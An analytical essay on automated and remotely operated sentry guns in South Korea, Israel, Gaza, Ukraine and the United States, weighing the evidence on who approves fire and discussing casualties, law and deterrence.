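The company's sales material is slightly better evidence, because it was written to attract buyers, not to answer critics. Samsung Techwin's *Intelligent Surveillance & Security Systems*, a brochure archived in 2015, describes a version called the SGR-1, which has an optional weapon station. The software can choose and track targets automatically, but the operator "can provide suppression" while guards are on their way. The brochure lists no automatic firing mode. *Samsung Techwin's latest*, on the trade site IFSEC Global, quotes sales literature describing the same gun as a "remote controlled system".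 Still, sales material can be wrong, or leave out what only a military customer would see. The brochure describes the SGR-1 as having "no blind-spots", but in 2010 Korean robotics researchers listed blind spots among the weaknesses of fixed guard robots.

### Three ways to explain the contradiction

Samsung may have built a prototype that could fire by itself, then removed the mode before the border trial. The change of name from SGR-A1 to SGR-1 might suggest this, but the dates do not support it. Samsung was already describing the key in 2007, while the gun was still in testing and before Lin and colleagues published their claim. The explanation works only if an even earlier prototype had the mode and Lin and colleagues had learned of it.

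Another possibility is that the gun had an automatic mode, which Samsung or the army locked. This would reconcile most of the statements, because Huh's "cannot" would describe the gun as delivered, while Lin and colleagues would be describing what its software could do. It is also technically plausible, since the gun already found, tracked and aimed at people by itself, and automatic fire might have needed only a small software change. But no published document or witness describes such a lock. The key that Samsung mentioned seems to have blocked all firing until someone turned it, not just automatic fire.

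The simplest explanation is that Lin and colleagues were wrong, perhaps because they assumed that a gun with automatic tracking could also fire automatically. The evidence favours this explanation but does not rule out an automatic mode that was locked. The guns on trial in 2010 were probably set to fire only with human approval, since the military official and the maker both described them that way and nobody with direct knowledge has contradicted them.

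A wiring diagram could settle much of the dispute by showing whether the computer could close the firing circuit without the key and the fire button. If the computer could, an investigator would need the army's specification of the operating modes and the acceptance test for the delivered version. Video from the trial is less likely to be available, because the gun's recorder reportedly kept footage for only 60 days.

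### The Super aEgis II

DoDAAM, another South Korean company, completed the Super aEgis II in 2010 and has been much more open about automatic fire. It told the BBC in 2015 that it first designed the gun to fire by itself, then added safeguards after customers raised doubts. Boulanin and Verbruggen, relying on the BBC's article, write that the gun has a speech system to question and warn people, and all three forms of fire control. For human-approved fire, the operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives a separate command to shoot.

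The safeguards added modes but kept the automatic one, though DoDAAM said that all its customers used human-approved fire. Its admission about the original design is more credible than its claim about customers, because the company knew its own design and gained little by reporting customers' doubts. It could know how each gun was set at delivery, but not necessarily how a foreign army set it later.

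DoDAAM, a South Korean company of the same period, openly said that it had built automatic fire into a sentry gun and then restricted it. This makes a locked automatic mode on Samsung's SGR-A1 more plausible. DoDAAM stayed in business after admitting to automatic fire, but Samsung had more to lose because it had a worldwide consumer brand to protect.

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are the documented foreign users of the gun, which reportedly protects air bases and some critical infrastructure there. This information also comes from the BBC's article, and Boulanin and Verbruggen's own map lists both countries as "allegedly" using such guns. StrategyPage (2011) reported that South Korea was installing Super aEgis II turrets along the DMZ, with human operators controlling whether they could fire, but Boulanin and Verbruggen mention only "potential deployment" there. They also repeat an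 allegation that the South Korean army used Athena, a mobile version, in combat in Iraq. One of the two articles they cite dates from 2005, five years before DoDAAM completed the Super aEgis II, so the allegation may concern a different machine.

Such a gun is harder to use safely at an air base than on an empty border, because mechanics, drivers and cleaners move around behind it. According to DoDAAM's data, the turret can rotate continuously through a full circle. Unless the installers fit end-stops or otherwise block part of that circle, the mount can point the gun at the people it protects.

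### Could sentry guns prevent a war?

Campaigners for a ban fear that autonomous weapons will make war more likely, because a government that risks fewer of its soldiers may be more willing to fight. Velez-Green argues that fixed guns on the Korean border would make war less likely. Leaders start wars when they expect to gain from them, and a stronger defence lowers that expectation. Because guns don't become tired, bored or afraid as human sentries do, even a gun that needs human approval to fire would raise the alarm sooner.

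Velez-Green thinks supervised fire would be an even stronger deterrent. Attackers could cross in waves or at several points at once, and an operator who had to approve every shot might fall behind. A sniper might escape before the operator approved a shot. South Korean troops are thinly spread along the 250 kilometres of border, and Seoul is only 56 kilometres to the south, so they would have to hold off an attack until reinforcements arrived.

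The argument about earlier alarms is convincing if the sensors work, which the 2007 tests put in doubt. The argument about firepower is weaker. The SGR-A1's machine gun reaches about 800 metres, so on flat ground each gun could cover 1.6 kilometres of front, and 157 guns could cover the whole border. But The Register judged that the ordinary weapons of an infantry company or battalion could easily destroy such posts, as could tanks and artillery. It expected the guns to serve mainly as a "sacrificial tripwire". They would delay an invasion only briefly, and would be more useful against a few people crossing at night, when an operator is much less likely to be overwhelmed.

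Deterrence also depends on what the other side believes. If Samsung publicly denies that its gun can fire by itself, North Korea has little reason to fear that it will. Doubt about the denial might deter some intruders. But Velez-Green argues that South Korea could never admit to an automatic mode. If so, it would give up much of the deterrence that is supposed to justify having one.

Automatic fire could also start the fighting it is meant to prevent. Velez-Green accepts that a supervised gun might shoot the wrong person before the operator could react. The operator would then disable it, remotely or with a switch on the gun, to prevent further deaths, but on this border one burst may be enough to bring return fire. In June 2024, North Korean soldiers carrying tools strayed several times over the line in the middle of the DMZ. South Korean troops fired warning shots and the soldiers went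 back, but a gun that treated every person as an enemy might have killed some of them.

Velez-Green responds to the danger of wrong targets by arguing that the DMZ is a controlled environment. According to the essay, the zone has no civilians and most refugees travel through China, Laos and Thailand, so an army can reasonably presume that anyone within range is a combatant. Samsung's engineers reportedly programmed the gun on that assumption. Velez-Green would not use such guns on the US-Mexico border, where most people who cross are not a military threat.

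South Korean patrols enter the demilitarized zone, and farmers live in Daeseong-dong, a village in its southern half. An army can keep guns away from a village and tell operators about patrols, but defectors arrive without warning. In 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the zone, climbed the fences and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks. The presumption that anyone in the zone is a combatant would have been correct in his case, but the law of war forbids attacking a soldier who is surrendering.

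The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise surrender if a person dropped their weapon and raised their hands, but not every defector can do that. The soldier who ran across the line at Panmunjom in 2017, for example, was under fire from his own side. DoDAAM reportedly planned software for the Super aEgis II that would distinguish friend from foe by uniform. This would make the problem worse, because defecting soldiers usually arrive in North Korean uniform.

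On open ground, an operator would usually have time to find out more about a person before the gun could hit them. By Velez-Green's figures, the SGR-A1 can spot a person about a mile (1.6 kilometres) away at night but can hit one only within 800 metres, and walking from the first distance to the second takes about nine minutes.

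## Israel's remotely fired guns around Gaza and in the West Bank

Israel's gun towers around Gaza have killed people, whereas no one has publicly documented a South Korean sentry gun firing at a person. The Israeli army began installing the towers in about 2007. The state-owned company Rafael makes them and sells them as Sentry Tech, and soldiers call them "Roeh-Yoreh", Hebrew for "sees, fires". People who have operated the guns or watched them in use say that a soldier in a control room aims and presses a button to fire.

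### The towers and their operators

StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010) describes an armoured tower about 4.6 metres tall and 1.8 metres across. A shelter at the top hides a machine gun with a night camera, and radar replaces the camera in fog. In 2007 the army's weekly magazine described plans for a heavy 0.5-inch gun, but Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* reports lighter 7.62 mm guns. The army may have changed its plans or used both types of gun.

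Greenberg (2008), in *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza*, reported that the army would soon declare the system operational. Two years later, Haaretz's *IDF's newest heroes* (2010) described a control room at Kissufim, near the fence. Six women aged 18 and 19 watched the screens, and the gun's operator had a separate seat on a raised platform. Press accounts give roughly this sequence:

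1. A sensor or a lookout detects someone near the fence.
2. The lookout reports the person and follows them on camera.
3. An officer decides whether the operator may fire.
4. The operator releases the safety catch, aims with a joystick and presses the button.

Trainees in Haaretz's *Lethal joysticks* recited the last two steps, first asking whether they had permission to fire. An officer who sees only the same blurred picture as the operator can make the same mistake. The officer is a better check if he or she knows something the picture doesn't show, for example that a farmer has arranged to harvest there that morning.

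Faulty software can also leave less time for both decisions. In *Women Soldiers in War Rooms on the Gaza Front* (Rotlevy, Harel and Daphna-Tekoah, 2024), a lookout from Nahal Oz, another base near the fence, recalled faults that could delay an alert until someone was 50 metres from the fence instead of 150 or 200. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second would then reach the fence in 33 seconds instead of 100 or more. The lookout said that commanders first blamed the women on duty and that only a later inquiry found the fault.

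### The planned automatic mode

Reports that the towers would fire by themselves go back mainly to one article, Defense News' *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border* (2007). It described operators who would push a button once someone had verified a target and authorised its destruction. According to Shachtman's summary of the same reporting, *Wouldn't you just love for them to be your neighbor?* (2009), the eventual goal was a system that needed no human, but an unnamed Israeli commander said the army would have to keep a "man in the loop" at least at first, to avoid tragic mistakes.

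Other outlets described human control less carefully. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) first said that the sensors "would shoot anything" that entered the border strip, then explained that an operator could authorise the target's destruction. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* noted that the gun needed a human to fire it "for now".

The commander's remark means the army probably considered automatic fire, but it does not show that Rafael built the mode. Later accounts describe only remote control. Harris (2016) visited a spot on the fence where soldiers in an observation room controlled both the camera and the machine gun, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that the gun could only alert an operator. The evidence from control rooms shows how soldiers normally fired the guns, but it does not settle whether the software could also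 fire them.

### Counting the dead

Cook (2010) reported in *Remote-controlled killing* that the army refused to say how many people the towers had killed. Cook cited Israeli media estimates of several dozen and reported that the army had admitted using the system to kill at least two Palestinians inside Gaza the previous December.

UN bodies have counted deaths near the fence without separating those caused by fire from the towers. The UN's humanitarian office counted civilians killed in the restricted strip inside Gaza, where Israel enforced limits on access with live fire. A UN Human Rights Council commission of inquiry investigated the mass protests of 2018, and its findings on live fire mainly concern snipers.

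| Deaths | Who counted | Period | Was the tower gun identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several dozen people | Israeli media, cited by Cook | Up to July 2010 | Yes, but without names or dates |
| At least two people | The army, cited by Cook | December 2009 | Yes |
| 22 civilians | UN humanitarian office | January 2009 to mid-2010 | No |
| 183 people shot dead at protests | UN commission of inquiry | 30 March to 31 December 2018 | No |
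| Several attackers | A lookout interviewed by Rotlevy and colleagues | 7 October 2023 | Yes |

The first and third figures are not directly comparable. The media estimate gives no starting date and may include fighters, whereas the UN counted only civilians killed from January 2009 onward and did not identify the weapon. Without a list of names, nobody can check how many deaths appear in both. The 183 protest deaths do not belong in the towers' total, because a soldier with a rifle could have fired any of those shots.

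### How the towers failed on 7 October 2023

When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, its drones disabled gun towers at the start of the assault. *Hamas Drones Targeted IDF* (Yaron, 2023) describes a Hamas video in which a drone places an explosive on a tower and the blast appears to disable it. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* summarises a similar account that four senior Israeli security officials gave The New York Times, in which drones bombed communications towers, surveillance centres and remote guns while snipers shot out cameras. The attackers and the officials are independent sources with direct knowledge, so the towers' failure is established.

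According to Stars and Stripes (2023), drones of the kind Hamas used cost as little as $6,500, while the fence had cost $1 billion. INSS's *Life and Death in the Hands of the Drone* reports that some of Hamas's drones landed on the generators that powered the communications towers. The army had planned to connect the guns by fibre-optic cable, but a cable would not help if the gun itself were destroyed.

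The army's inquiry into the fall of the Nahal Oz base suggests a slower collapse than The Times of Israel described when it wrote that these attacks "instantly" left the border defenceless. According to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, a lookout reported the first attackers at 6:31 a.m., before they broke through the fence, and others reported new breaches at 6:33 and 6:38. By 6:42 their officer, Captain Shir Eilat, was giving nearby forces a full picture of enemy positions. The lookout interviewed by Rotlevy and colleagues said Eilat also killed several attackers with the tower gun before it stopped working. The control room therefore had some working cameras and at least one working gun during the attack, though it is unclear how long the gun lasted.

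Even undamaged guns might not have stopped so many attackers. In 2010 Haaretz described similar facilities at all four battalions on the border. If each still had one gun operator in 2023, soldiers could fire only four guns at a time, but the attackers broke through in about 30 places. The army may have added operator stations since 2010, but the number of free operators limits how many engagements any such system can handle at once.

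The backups were also missing. All three observation balloons had stopped working weeks earlier, and the army had put off repairs until after the holidays, according to Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology*. Avner Barnea, a former officer of Israel's internal security service, told Globes that the guns were visible to everyone and that planners had not asked what would replace the technology if it failed. The Nahal Oz base had one sentry at its gate. Soldiers held out in its control room until about noon, when attackers set fire to it. Most of the 22 soldiers sheltering there and in the next room died.

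A drone can destroy a gun that fires by itself as easily as a remotely fired one, so automatic fire would have helped only where a gun survived but lost contact with its operator. Even there, it could have hit the wrong people. By late morning attackers were taking captives back to Gaza, and helicopter pilots who saw a stolen Humvee did not attack it because they suspected that it held kidnapped soldiers. A gun set to shoot at anyone crossing the fence would have fired even when captives might be present.

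### Where to put the control room

After the attack, many bereaved parents wanted the control rooms moved away from the border. Most of the serving and former soldiers who discussed the question with Rotlevy and colleagues disagreed. A commander can walk into a control room beside the battalion, look at the screen and question the lookout, which is quicker than telephoning a distant headquarters. One senior officer said the deputy commander at Kissufim did this on 7 October before deciding where to send troops.

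Simple precautions also helped protect the women in the control room at the Kerem Shalom base. A battalion commander who had visited earlier had ordered the outside handle removed from the room's metal door. On the day of the attack, a sergeant shouted at soldiers to bolt the door, and the women inside survived.

It is probably best to keep the main control room near the border and have a second one in the rear that can take over its guns. The second room would need a way to lock out the first, because attackers who captured a working console might otherwise turn the guns on Israeli troops. Lookouts told Rotlevy and colleagues about instructions to smash their screens or cameras before abandoning a post. That would protect intelligence, but a gun may stay connected after a screen is broken.

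### The Hebron turret

In September 2022 the army installed a remotely controlled turret above a busy checkpoint in Hebron, in the West Bank. Its maker, the Israeli company Smart Shooter, specialises in software that helps people aim. Early reports mentioned stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. According to Buxbaum, the army later said that the turret could fire only sponge-tipped bullets and would not use live fire. The army described the installation as a test of approved ways to disperse crowds.

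The OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022) describes a system that "autonomously tracks and fires at targets", but it is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and should not count as separate evidence. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times (2022), Smart Shooter's chief executive said that a person always chooses the target. The disagreement may be partly about wording. With Smart Shooter's rifle sights, a person picks the target and holds the trigger, and the computer releases the shot when the aim is right. If the turret works similarly, the computer times a shot that a person has already approved.

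Hebron residents and activists objected to having such a weapon in a crowded neighbourhood, and some accused the army of testing products on Palestinians before companies sold them abroad. In Al Arub, a refugee camp with similar turrets, residents told the Los Angeles Times that the guns had repeatedly drenched the camp in tear gas. One shopkeeper said people there knew not to open a door or window. Remote operation protects soldiers from stones, but it can also make frequent firing easier. Even a sponge-tipped bullet can kill if it hits the head.

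The army has not published how often the turret in its Hebron trial fired or whom it hit. Its promise about live fire applies only to that turret. In late 2024, Israel's Army Radio reported plans for dozens of Sentry Tech towers, which fire live ammunition, at settlement entrances and other points in the West Bank. According to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*, manufacturing had begun and a reconnaissance unit would operate the guns. These reports are good evidence of a plan, but they do not show how many towers the army has since put into service.

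### Guns on cranes inside Gaza

Under the October 2025 ceasefire, Israeli forces hold part of Gaza behind a boundary called the yellow line, marked with yellow concrete blocks. In June 2026 residents began describing machine guns on cranes in the Israeli-held area. Carroll (2026), in *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans*, reported 23 cranes with remotely operated guns, citing human rights groups and journalists in Gaza. One of those journalists, Tamer Nahed, said the cranes were about 30 metres tall and claimed that their guns had killed three people in two days, including a five-year-old girl. The UN children's agency, Unicef, said a crane-mounted gun had shot a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent.

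The guns probably exist, since several people and organisations in Gaza described them. The evidence about who fired each shot is weaker. Nahed described the fire as random and almost continuous, but someone on the ground cannot see whether an operator chose a target. *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans* (Mohanna and Bigot, 2026) reports that residents now avoid rooftops and open areas. The word "automatic" in the title does not show that the guns fire without an operator, because any machine gun that keeps firing while someone holds the trigger is automatic.

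Mounting the gun on a crane lets the operator see and hit much more. A three-metre wall hides about 33 metres of ground from a gun 30 metres up and 300 metres away. The same wall would hide more than 560 metres of ground from a gun at the same distance on one of the older 4.6-metre towers. The extra height could help an operator tell a child from a fighter, but it also puts many more tents and streets within the gun's line of fire.

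Residents and Hamas officials said in July that Israel had moved the yellow blocks marking the boundary forward and displaced more people, according to the South China Morning Post's *Gazans uprooted as Israel expands ‘yellow line’ military zone* (2026). A family could therefore end up inside a forbidden zone without having moved. If the army changes the boundary, it should treat this as a change to the gun's permitted sector, check again for civilians and warn the public before anyone fires.

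Israeli accounts suggest that some troops had orders to fire less. In June, field commanders said the army had told them to use arrest procedures instead of lethal fire near the ceasefire line, but the army denied any change (Green Shaulov, 2026, *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line*). In August, reservists complained that they had to watch suspected Hamas preparations without permission to strike (Ganot, 2026, *IDF troops say they can see Hamas operating beyond ceasefire line*). These accounts are hard to reconcile with near-continuous fire from the cranes. Different units may have had different rules, and the guns' firing logs would show whether they did.

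### Reporters, censors and UN investigators

Since October 2023 Israel has barred foreign journalists from entering Gaza independently, allowing only visits escorted by the army. The Foreign Press Association, which represents international media in Israel and the Palestinian territories, has challenged the ban in Israel's Supreme Court. The court rejected its first petition in January 2024 on security grounds. The association filed a second that September, and the court repeatedly gave the government more time to respond.

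In January 2026 the government argued that the ban should remain even during a ceasefire, because independent entry would endanger both reporters and soldiers. The court again postponed its decision, though it may have ruled since. The government's argument is weaker in a ceasefire than during heavy fighting, since aid workers enter regularly and reporters are willing to accept similar risks.

News organisations in Israel must submit many security stories to a military censor before publication, and may not reveal what it removes. The censor says it aims to block information that would help an enemy. In 2024 it blocked 1,635 articles and cut parts of 6,265 others, according to figures obtained by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Israeli reports about the towers are still useful, but a lack of reports about bad shots is only weak evidence that there were none. Even Rotlevy and colleagues,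 who worked independently of the army, deleted some interview passages to protect classified information.

Israel also refused to cooperate with the UN inquiry into the 2018 protests, and in 2025 it was still denying access to the commission that the Human Rights Council created in 2021. It considers the council biased and objects to the commission's open-ended mandate. Without access, investigators can interview witnesses by video or in other countries, but they cannot measure the line of fire from a tower or question its operator.

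### Policing rules or the law of war

Either of two sets of rules may apply to a soldier who fires from one of these towers. Under the law of war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters without waiting for them to threaten anyone, but may attack civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. The stricter policing rules, which come from human rights law, allow intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and require a warning where possible.

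The UN commission on the 2018 protests applied policing rules because it considered the demonstrations civilian in nature, despite some violence. It found that Israeli forces had no lawful grounds for live fire in almost all the cases it investigated, with possible exceptions in two incidents. If policing rules apply, they are especially demanding for a remotely fired gun, because an operator in a protected room cannot claim self-defence against someone throwing a stone at a tower. The operator could lawfully fire only if somebody else's life were under threat.

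Israel replies that it is in a continuing armed conflict with Hamas, that Hamas used the protests as cover for attacks, and that a crowd breaking through the fence could reach nearby homes within minutes. The government told Israel's Supreme Court that even where policing rules applied within that conflict, troops could fire at the legs of leading rioters as a last resort against a real and imminent danger. In May 2018 the court accepted the government's position and rejected petitions from human rights groups. The detailed rules for opening fire remained classified.

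The October 2023 attack shows that the danger Israel described was real. Both sets of rules would allow an operator to fire at dozens of armed men driving at the fence. The case for lethal fire is much weaker when one unidentified person is walking towards the fence. Additional Protocol I, which Israel has not joined, requires soldiers to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Firing at the legs is also a weak safeguard if the weapon is a machine gun hundreds of metres away, since a burst can hit any part of the body or someone standing behind the target.

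The safer course is to arrest the person, as the Israeli officers said their troops had orders to do in June 2026, but that requires soldiers nearby. If an army replaces its patrols with gun towers, an operator may have several minutes to watch someone but still be able only to shoot them or let them through.

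## Counter-drone turrets in Ukraine and the United States

Unlike Israel's gun towers, which fire at people, Ukraine's newest turrets are meant for drones. Software does most of the target finding, tracking and aiming. On 12 October 2026 the defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, said the armed forces had hundreds of heavy-calibre turrets for use against jet-powered drones, according to Texty.org.ua's *Україна масштабує боротьбу з реактивними дронами* (2026). He did not say how many of them aim automatically, and officials have published even less about who decides to fire.

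### Sky Sentinel and its successors

UNITED24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, presented a turret called Sky Sentinel in May 2025. It is a .50-calibre (12.7 mm) machine gun on a trailer, which takes data from a radar and can rotate 360 degrees. The mechanical parts have to fit very tightly because, according to UAS Vision's *Sky Sentinel*, a shift of one millimetre can throw the aim off by dozens of metres at range. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) gives a price of $150,000 per turret and lists short range and bad weather among the turret's limits.

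Kyiv Post quoted the developers as saying that the turret "detects, tracks, calculates the trajectory, and fires. All autonomously". Kyiv Post and RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils AI-powered air defense turret, already shoots down Shahed UAVs* (2025) both took this from UNITED24 Media, the news outlet of the fundraising platform UNITED24. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine deploys AI turrets against record Russian drone attacks* attributes a similar claim to the fundraising campaign. These reports therefore count as a single source, one that was raising money. UNITED24 offered to write on the turret the name of anyone who gave $1,000 or more.

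The developers know their own design, but they stood to gain a lot from being believed, so automatic fire rates only as "asserted" on the four-grade scale. The Army's summary also describes the turret as engaging targets autonomously, but mentions no American test of it. The developers' wording also doesn't rule out human control, since a person may still have to authorize fire even if nobody has to aim the gun.

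The defence ministry was more precise about a compact front-line turret from a company in Brave1, the government's programme for new defence technology. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret* (May 2026), the turret finds and tracks a drone and calculates its path, but the operator confirms the engagement by pressing one button, which makes this human-approved fire. The OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI Turrets for Autonomous Drone Interception in Combat* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, describes the same turret as intercepting drones autonomously and omits the operator's confirmation, so anyone relying on it would misclassify the turret.

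The turrets in Kyiv are the hardest to classify. President Zelensky announced on 4 October 2026 that the capital had at least 12, with eight more to come in the surrounding region, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser on defence technology, wrote that artificial intelligence controls the guns, as RBC-Ukraine reported in *У Києві встановили 12 турелей зі ШІ проти реактивних "Шахедів"*. The Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta then wrote that a neural network would make the decision to fire (*В Киеве установили зенитные турели с ИИ*, 2026). It gave no source and had an obvious interest in frightening people in Kyiv.

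| Turret | What the software does | Who approves fire | Grade for the approval claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Sentinel, 2025 | Everything, according to its developers | Nobody, on the same account | Asserted |
| Front-line turret, May 2026 | Detects, tracks and predicts the path | The operator, with one button | Probable |
| Kyiv turrets, October 2026 | Detects and tracks | Officials have not said | Open |

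"Probable" here applies to the turret as the ministry described it. Some units may not use the button, and the software may have other modes.

### Is there time to press a button?

A drone's speed alone does not determine whether the Kyiv turrets need automatic fire. In October, a Ukrainian interceptor shot down a Geran-5, a Russian jet-powered attack drone, at 430 km/h (Safronov, 2026, *1020th Brigade’s Jet Drone Shoots Down Geran-5 at 430 km/h*). At that speed, the drone crosses the last kilometre, roughly the turrets' maximum range, in 8.4 seconds. But with a longer-range radar, an operator could approve the target before it comes within range.

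The number of drones matters more. Russia launched about 100 Geran-5s in two nights, according to UNN's *У Повітряних силах заявили про перші збиття реактивних дронів рф з турелей* (2026). If 50 of them reached Kyiv within ten minutes, one would arrive every 12 seconds. One person could not check targets for the whole city at that rate, but each of the 12 turrets would face only about four drones. Human approval therefore looks feasible even in a raid that heavy, provided every turret has an operator. If the government still prefers automatic fire because it requires fewer soldiers, it should give that as the reason.

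### The interception figures

Yurii Ihnat, the air force spokesman, said on 5 October that automated turrets had shot down several kinds of drone, including the Geran-5. He had doubted that they could hit anything so fast, but their use in combat convinced him, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*. The claim is probably true, since Ihnat speaks for the service that operates such turrets, though his other remarks were more modest than the headlines.

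Two days later an interviewer asked Ihnat whether turrets explained a rise in the number of jet drones shot down, and he said they did not. In InternetUA's *Боротьба з реактивними БПЛА* (2026), he says that the turrets reach up to a kilometre in suitable weather and that their chance of a hit falls considerably once a drone starts to dive. He also said their percentage of kills was fairly low because Ukraine needed more turrets. He was probably talking about their share of all the drones shot down, since extra turrets would not make each turret more accurate.

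The defence ministry's largest figure may include targets that the turrets did not hit. On 29 October the ministry credited automated turrets with more than 60 targets in "private air defence", a scheme in which companies field their own crews (Ukrinform's *Приватна ППО знищила вже понад 60 цілей за допомогою автоматизованих турелей*, 2026). Vivdych (2026), in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*, noted that the ministry had given the same figure on 14 October for all the private teams. Those teams also use drones, according to the headline of Berezhna's *Приватна ППО в Україні* (2026). The turrets' own total may have reached 60 in the following two weeks, but it is at least as likely that someone in the press office credited the turrets with the whole total.

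| Claim | Where it comes from | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| A Sky Sentinel prototype shot down four Shahed drones | UNITED24 Media, 2025 | None; the outlet withheld details for security |
| Sky Sentinel shot down at least six drones | A military officer, speaking to Business Insider, 2025 | None |
| Turrets shot down Geran-5s | Ihnat, October 2026 | None |
| Turrets in private air defence hit more than 60 targets | Defence ministry, October 2026 | Vivdych found the figure in an earlier, broader claim |
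| Turrets shot down dozens of drones over Kyiv in a month | Defence ministry, October 2026 | None |

The officer's count of six, which DroneXL (2025) relayed, may include the prototype's four, so adding the two figures could count some twice. Only the private crews' results come with a figure for effort. An armed forces official counted more than 50 targets shot down in nearly 400 shifts (Censor.NET's *Private air defense companies have already shot down more than 50*), or about one for every eight shifts. This is not a hit rate, because a crew may fire several times in one shift and not at all in the next.

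National interception rates do not show how well the turrets perform, because aircraft, missiles, interceptor drones and jamming also contributed to them. In early October Zelensky said that Ukraine was shooting down 50–55% of jet drones, and sometimes 60%. Over the whole month about a third got through, according to *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026). On 19 October Zelensky said that the turrets were destroying Shaheds very well and promised new orders (RBC-Ukraine's *Турелі дуже добре знищують "Шахеди", будуть нові замовлення*). That may be true, but a buyer would need to know how many drones the turrets fired at and missed, and no official has published that number.

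### What wartime reporting leaves out

Ukraine bans the filming of air defences in operation. The ban is easy to justify because a video can show Russia where a gun is. Crews can move turrets mounted on trailers, but they may not have time to do so between two raids on the same night. The ban also means that almost all public footage comes from the people who operate or sell the guns.

Such footage leaves out unsuccessful engagements. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* (2026) includes a ministry picture of a front-line turret bringing down a drone on 9 May. The picture is decent evidence of one hit, but it does not show how many drones the turret had missed before then or whether an operator pressed the button.

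No official account shows where the bullets went. Beskrestnov warned residents to keep away from windows during air raids. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a reserve air force officer, told NV that the danger was falling wreckage and that the turrets do not fire towards apartment windows. But he also described them as firing a cloud of shrapnel, which fits a .50-calibre machine gun less well than larger guns with bursting shells, such as the Skynex system he mentions. Machine guns normally fire solid bullets. Even if three bullets in a burst of 25 hit the drone, the other 22 come down elsewhere, and they can travel more than six kilometres.

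Publishing monthly totals of bursts fired, drones hit, and people or buildings struck by bullets would reveal little to Russia about where the turrets are. If the bullets have landed harmlessly, the totals would also be the best response to *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*.

### Bullfrog and US bases

In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a turret from Allen Control Systems, for a counter-drone system that travels on two light vehicles. The prototype contract is worth $6.2 million, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026). Bullfrog is mobile in this role, but the same kind of turret could stand on a roof or a concrete base. Bullfrog's software finds, identifies and tracks targets for a 7.62 mm machine gun, then presents them to an operator.

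The company sells Bullfrog for use against drones, but its footage shows the turret switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. TechSpot saw no sign of software that would stop it from picking out people. The footage is fairly good evidence that the turret can track things on the ground, since the manufacturer chose to show it, but weaker evidence that nothing bars human targets, because a promotional video would not necessarily reveal such software.

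The maker says that a human must approve each shot. TechSpot quotes no Marine Corps statement on this and refers instead to the Pentagon's general rule on human judgment. It also argues that the final button press "means little" when software has selected, tracked and recommended the target. That criticism goes too far for drones, since an operator with a radar picture and a list of friendly flights can know things the camera does not show. It is much stronger if the target is a person, because the operator may have only the camera picture and the computer's label to go on.

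No public source reports such a turret at a fixed site on a US base. TechSpot reports, without naming locations, that the Army and Navy are already deploying Bullfrog, and Vincent's account of Defense Secretary Hegseth's November guidance on counter-drone weapons does not mention gun turrets. US bases may still get them. The guidance states that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection against drones, and the Army's paper on Sky Sentinel recommends that the Army adopt similar cheap, automated weapons. But a base next to a town has a good reason to prefer jammers, since even a 7.62 mm bullet can travel more than three kilometres.

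### The case for automatic fire at drones

Automatic fire is easiest to accept when the target is a drone, because there is nobody on board who could be killed or try to surrender. If the drone is flying at a power station, firing too late may also lead to deaths on the ground. The US exemption for static defence rests on similar reasoning, and the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would allow such fire, within limits.

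The argument assumes that the gun hits only drones. UNITED24 Media wrote of Sky Sentinel that "if it flies and enters" the turret's zone, the system handles the rest. That description also covers helicopters. Ihnat says Ukrainian helicopter crews hunt ordinary Shaheds, which fly at under 200 km/h, so helicopters and their targets share airspace at similar speeds, and a speed filter cannot tell them apart. The filter would work better against jet drones, but fighter aircraft hunt those.

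Ukraine keeps its guns and aircraft apart. Ihnat explained that ground-based air defences cannot operate where the air force's own planes are flying, because of the risk. His statement is the best available evidence on the danger to crews, since it shows that the air force takes the danger seriously and relies on an operating rule, rather than the gun itself, to prevent it. Nobody has publicly reported a turret hitting a Ukrainian aircraft, but this is only mildly reassuring because filming is banned. The rule also depends on pilots staying where planners expect them. A damaged helicopter taking the shortest way home may fly straight into a turret's zone, where a human with a radio would be useful.

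The direction of fire matters more to the safety of people on the ground than who approves it. An operator with eight seconds cannot work out where missed shots will land, but an engineer can do this in advance. Ihnat says that crews place turrets on the approaches to a site, not at the site itself. The turret therefore fires outwards, perhaps over fields, as a drone approaches, but has to fire back towards the site once the drone has passed. Preventing the turret from firing inwards gives up this second chance to hit the drone, which may be worthwhile beside an apartment block but not beside an isolated substation. The sites Beskrestnov gives as examples include warehouses, factories, bridges and substations, so one rule will not suit them all.

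### Turning a drone gun on people

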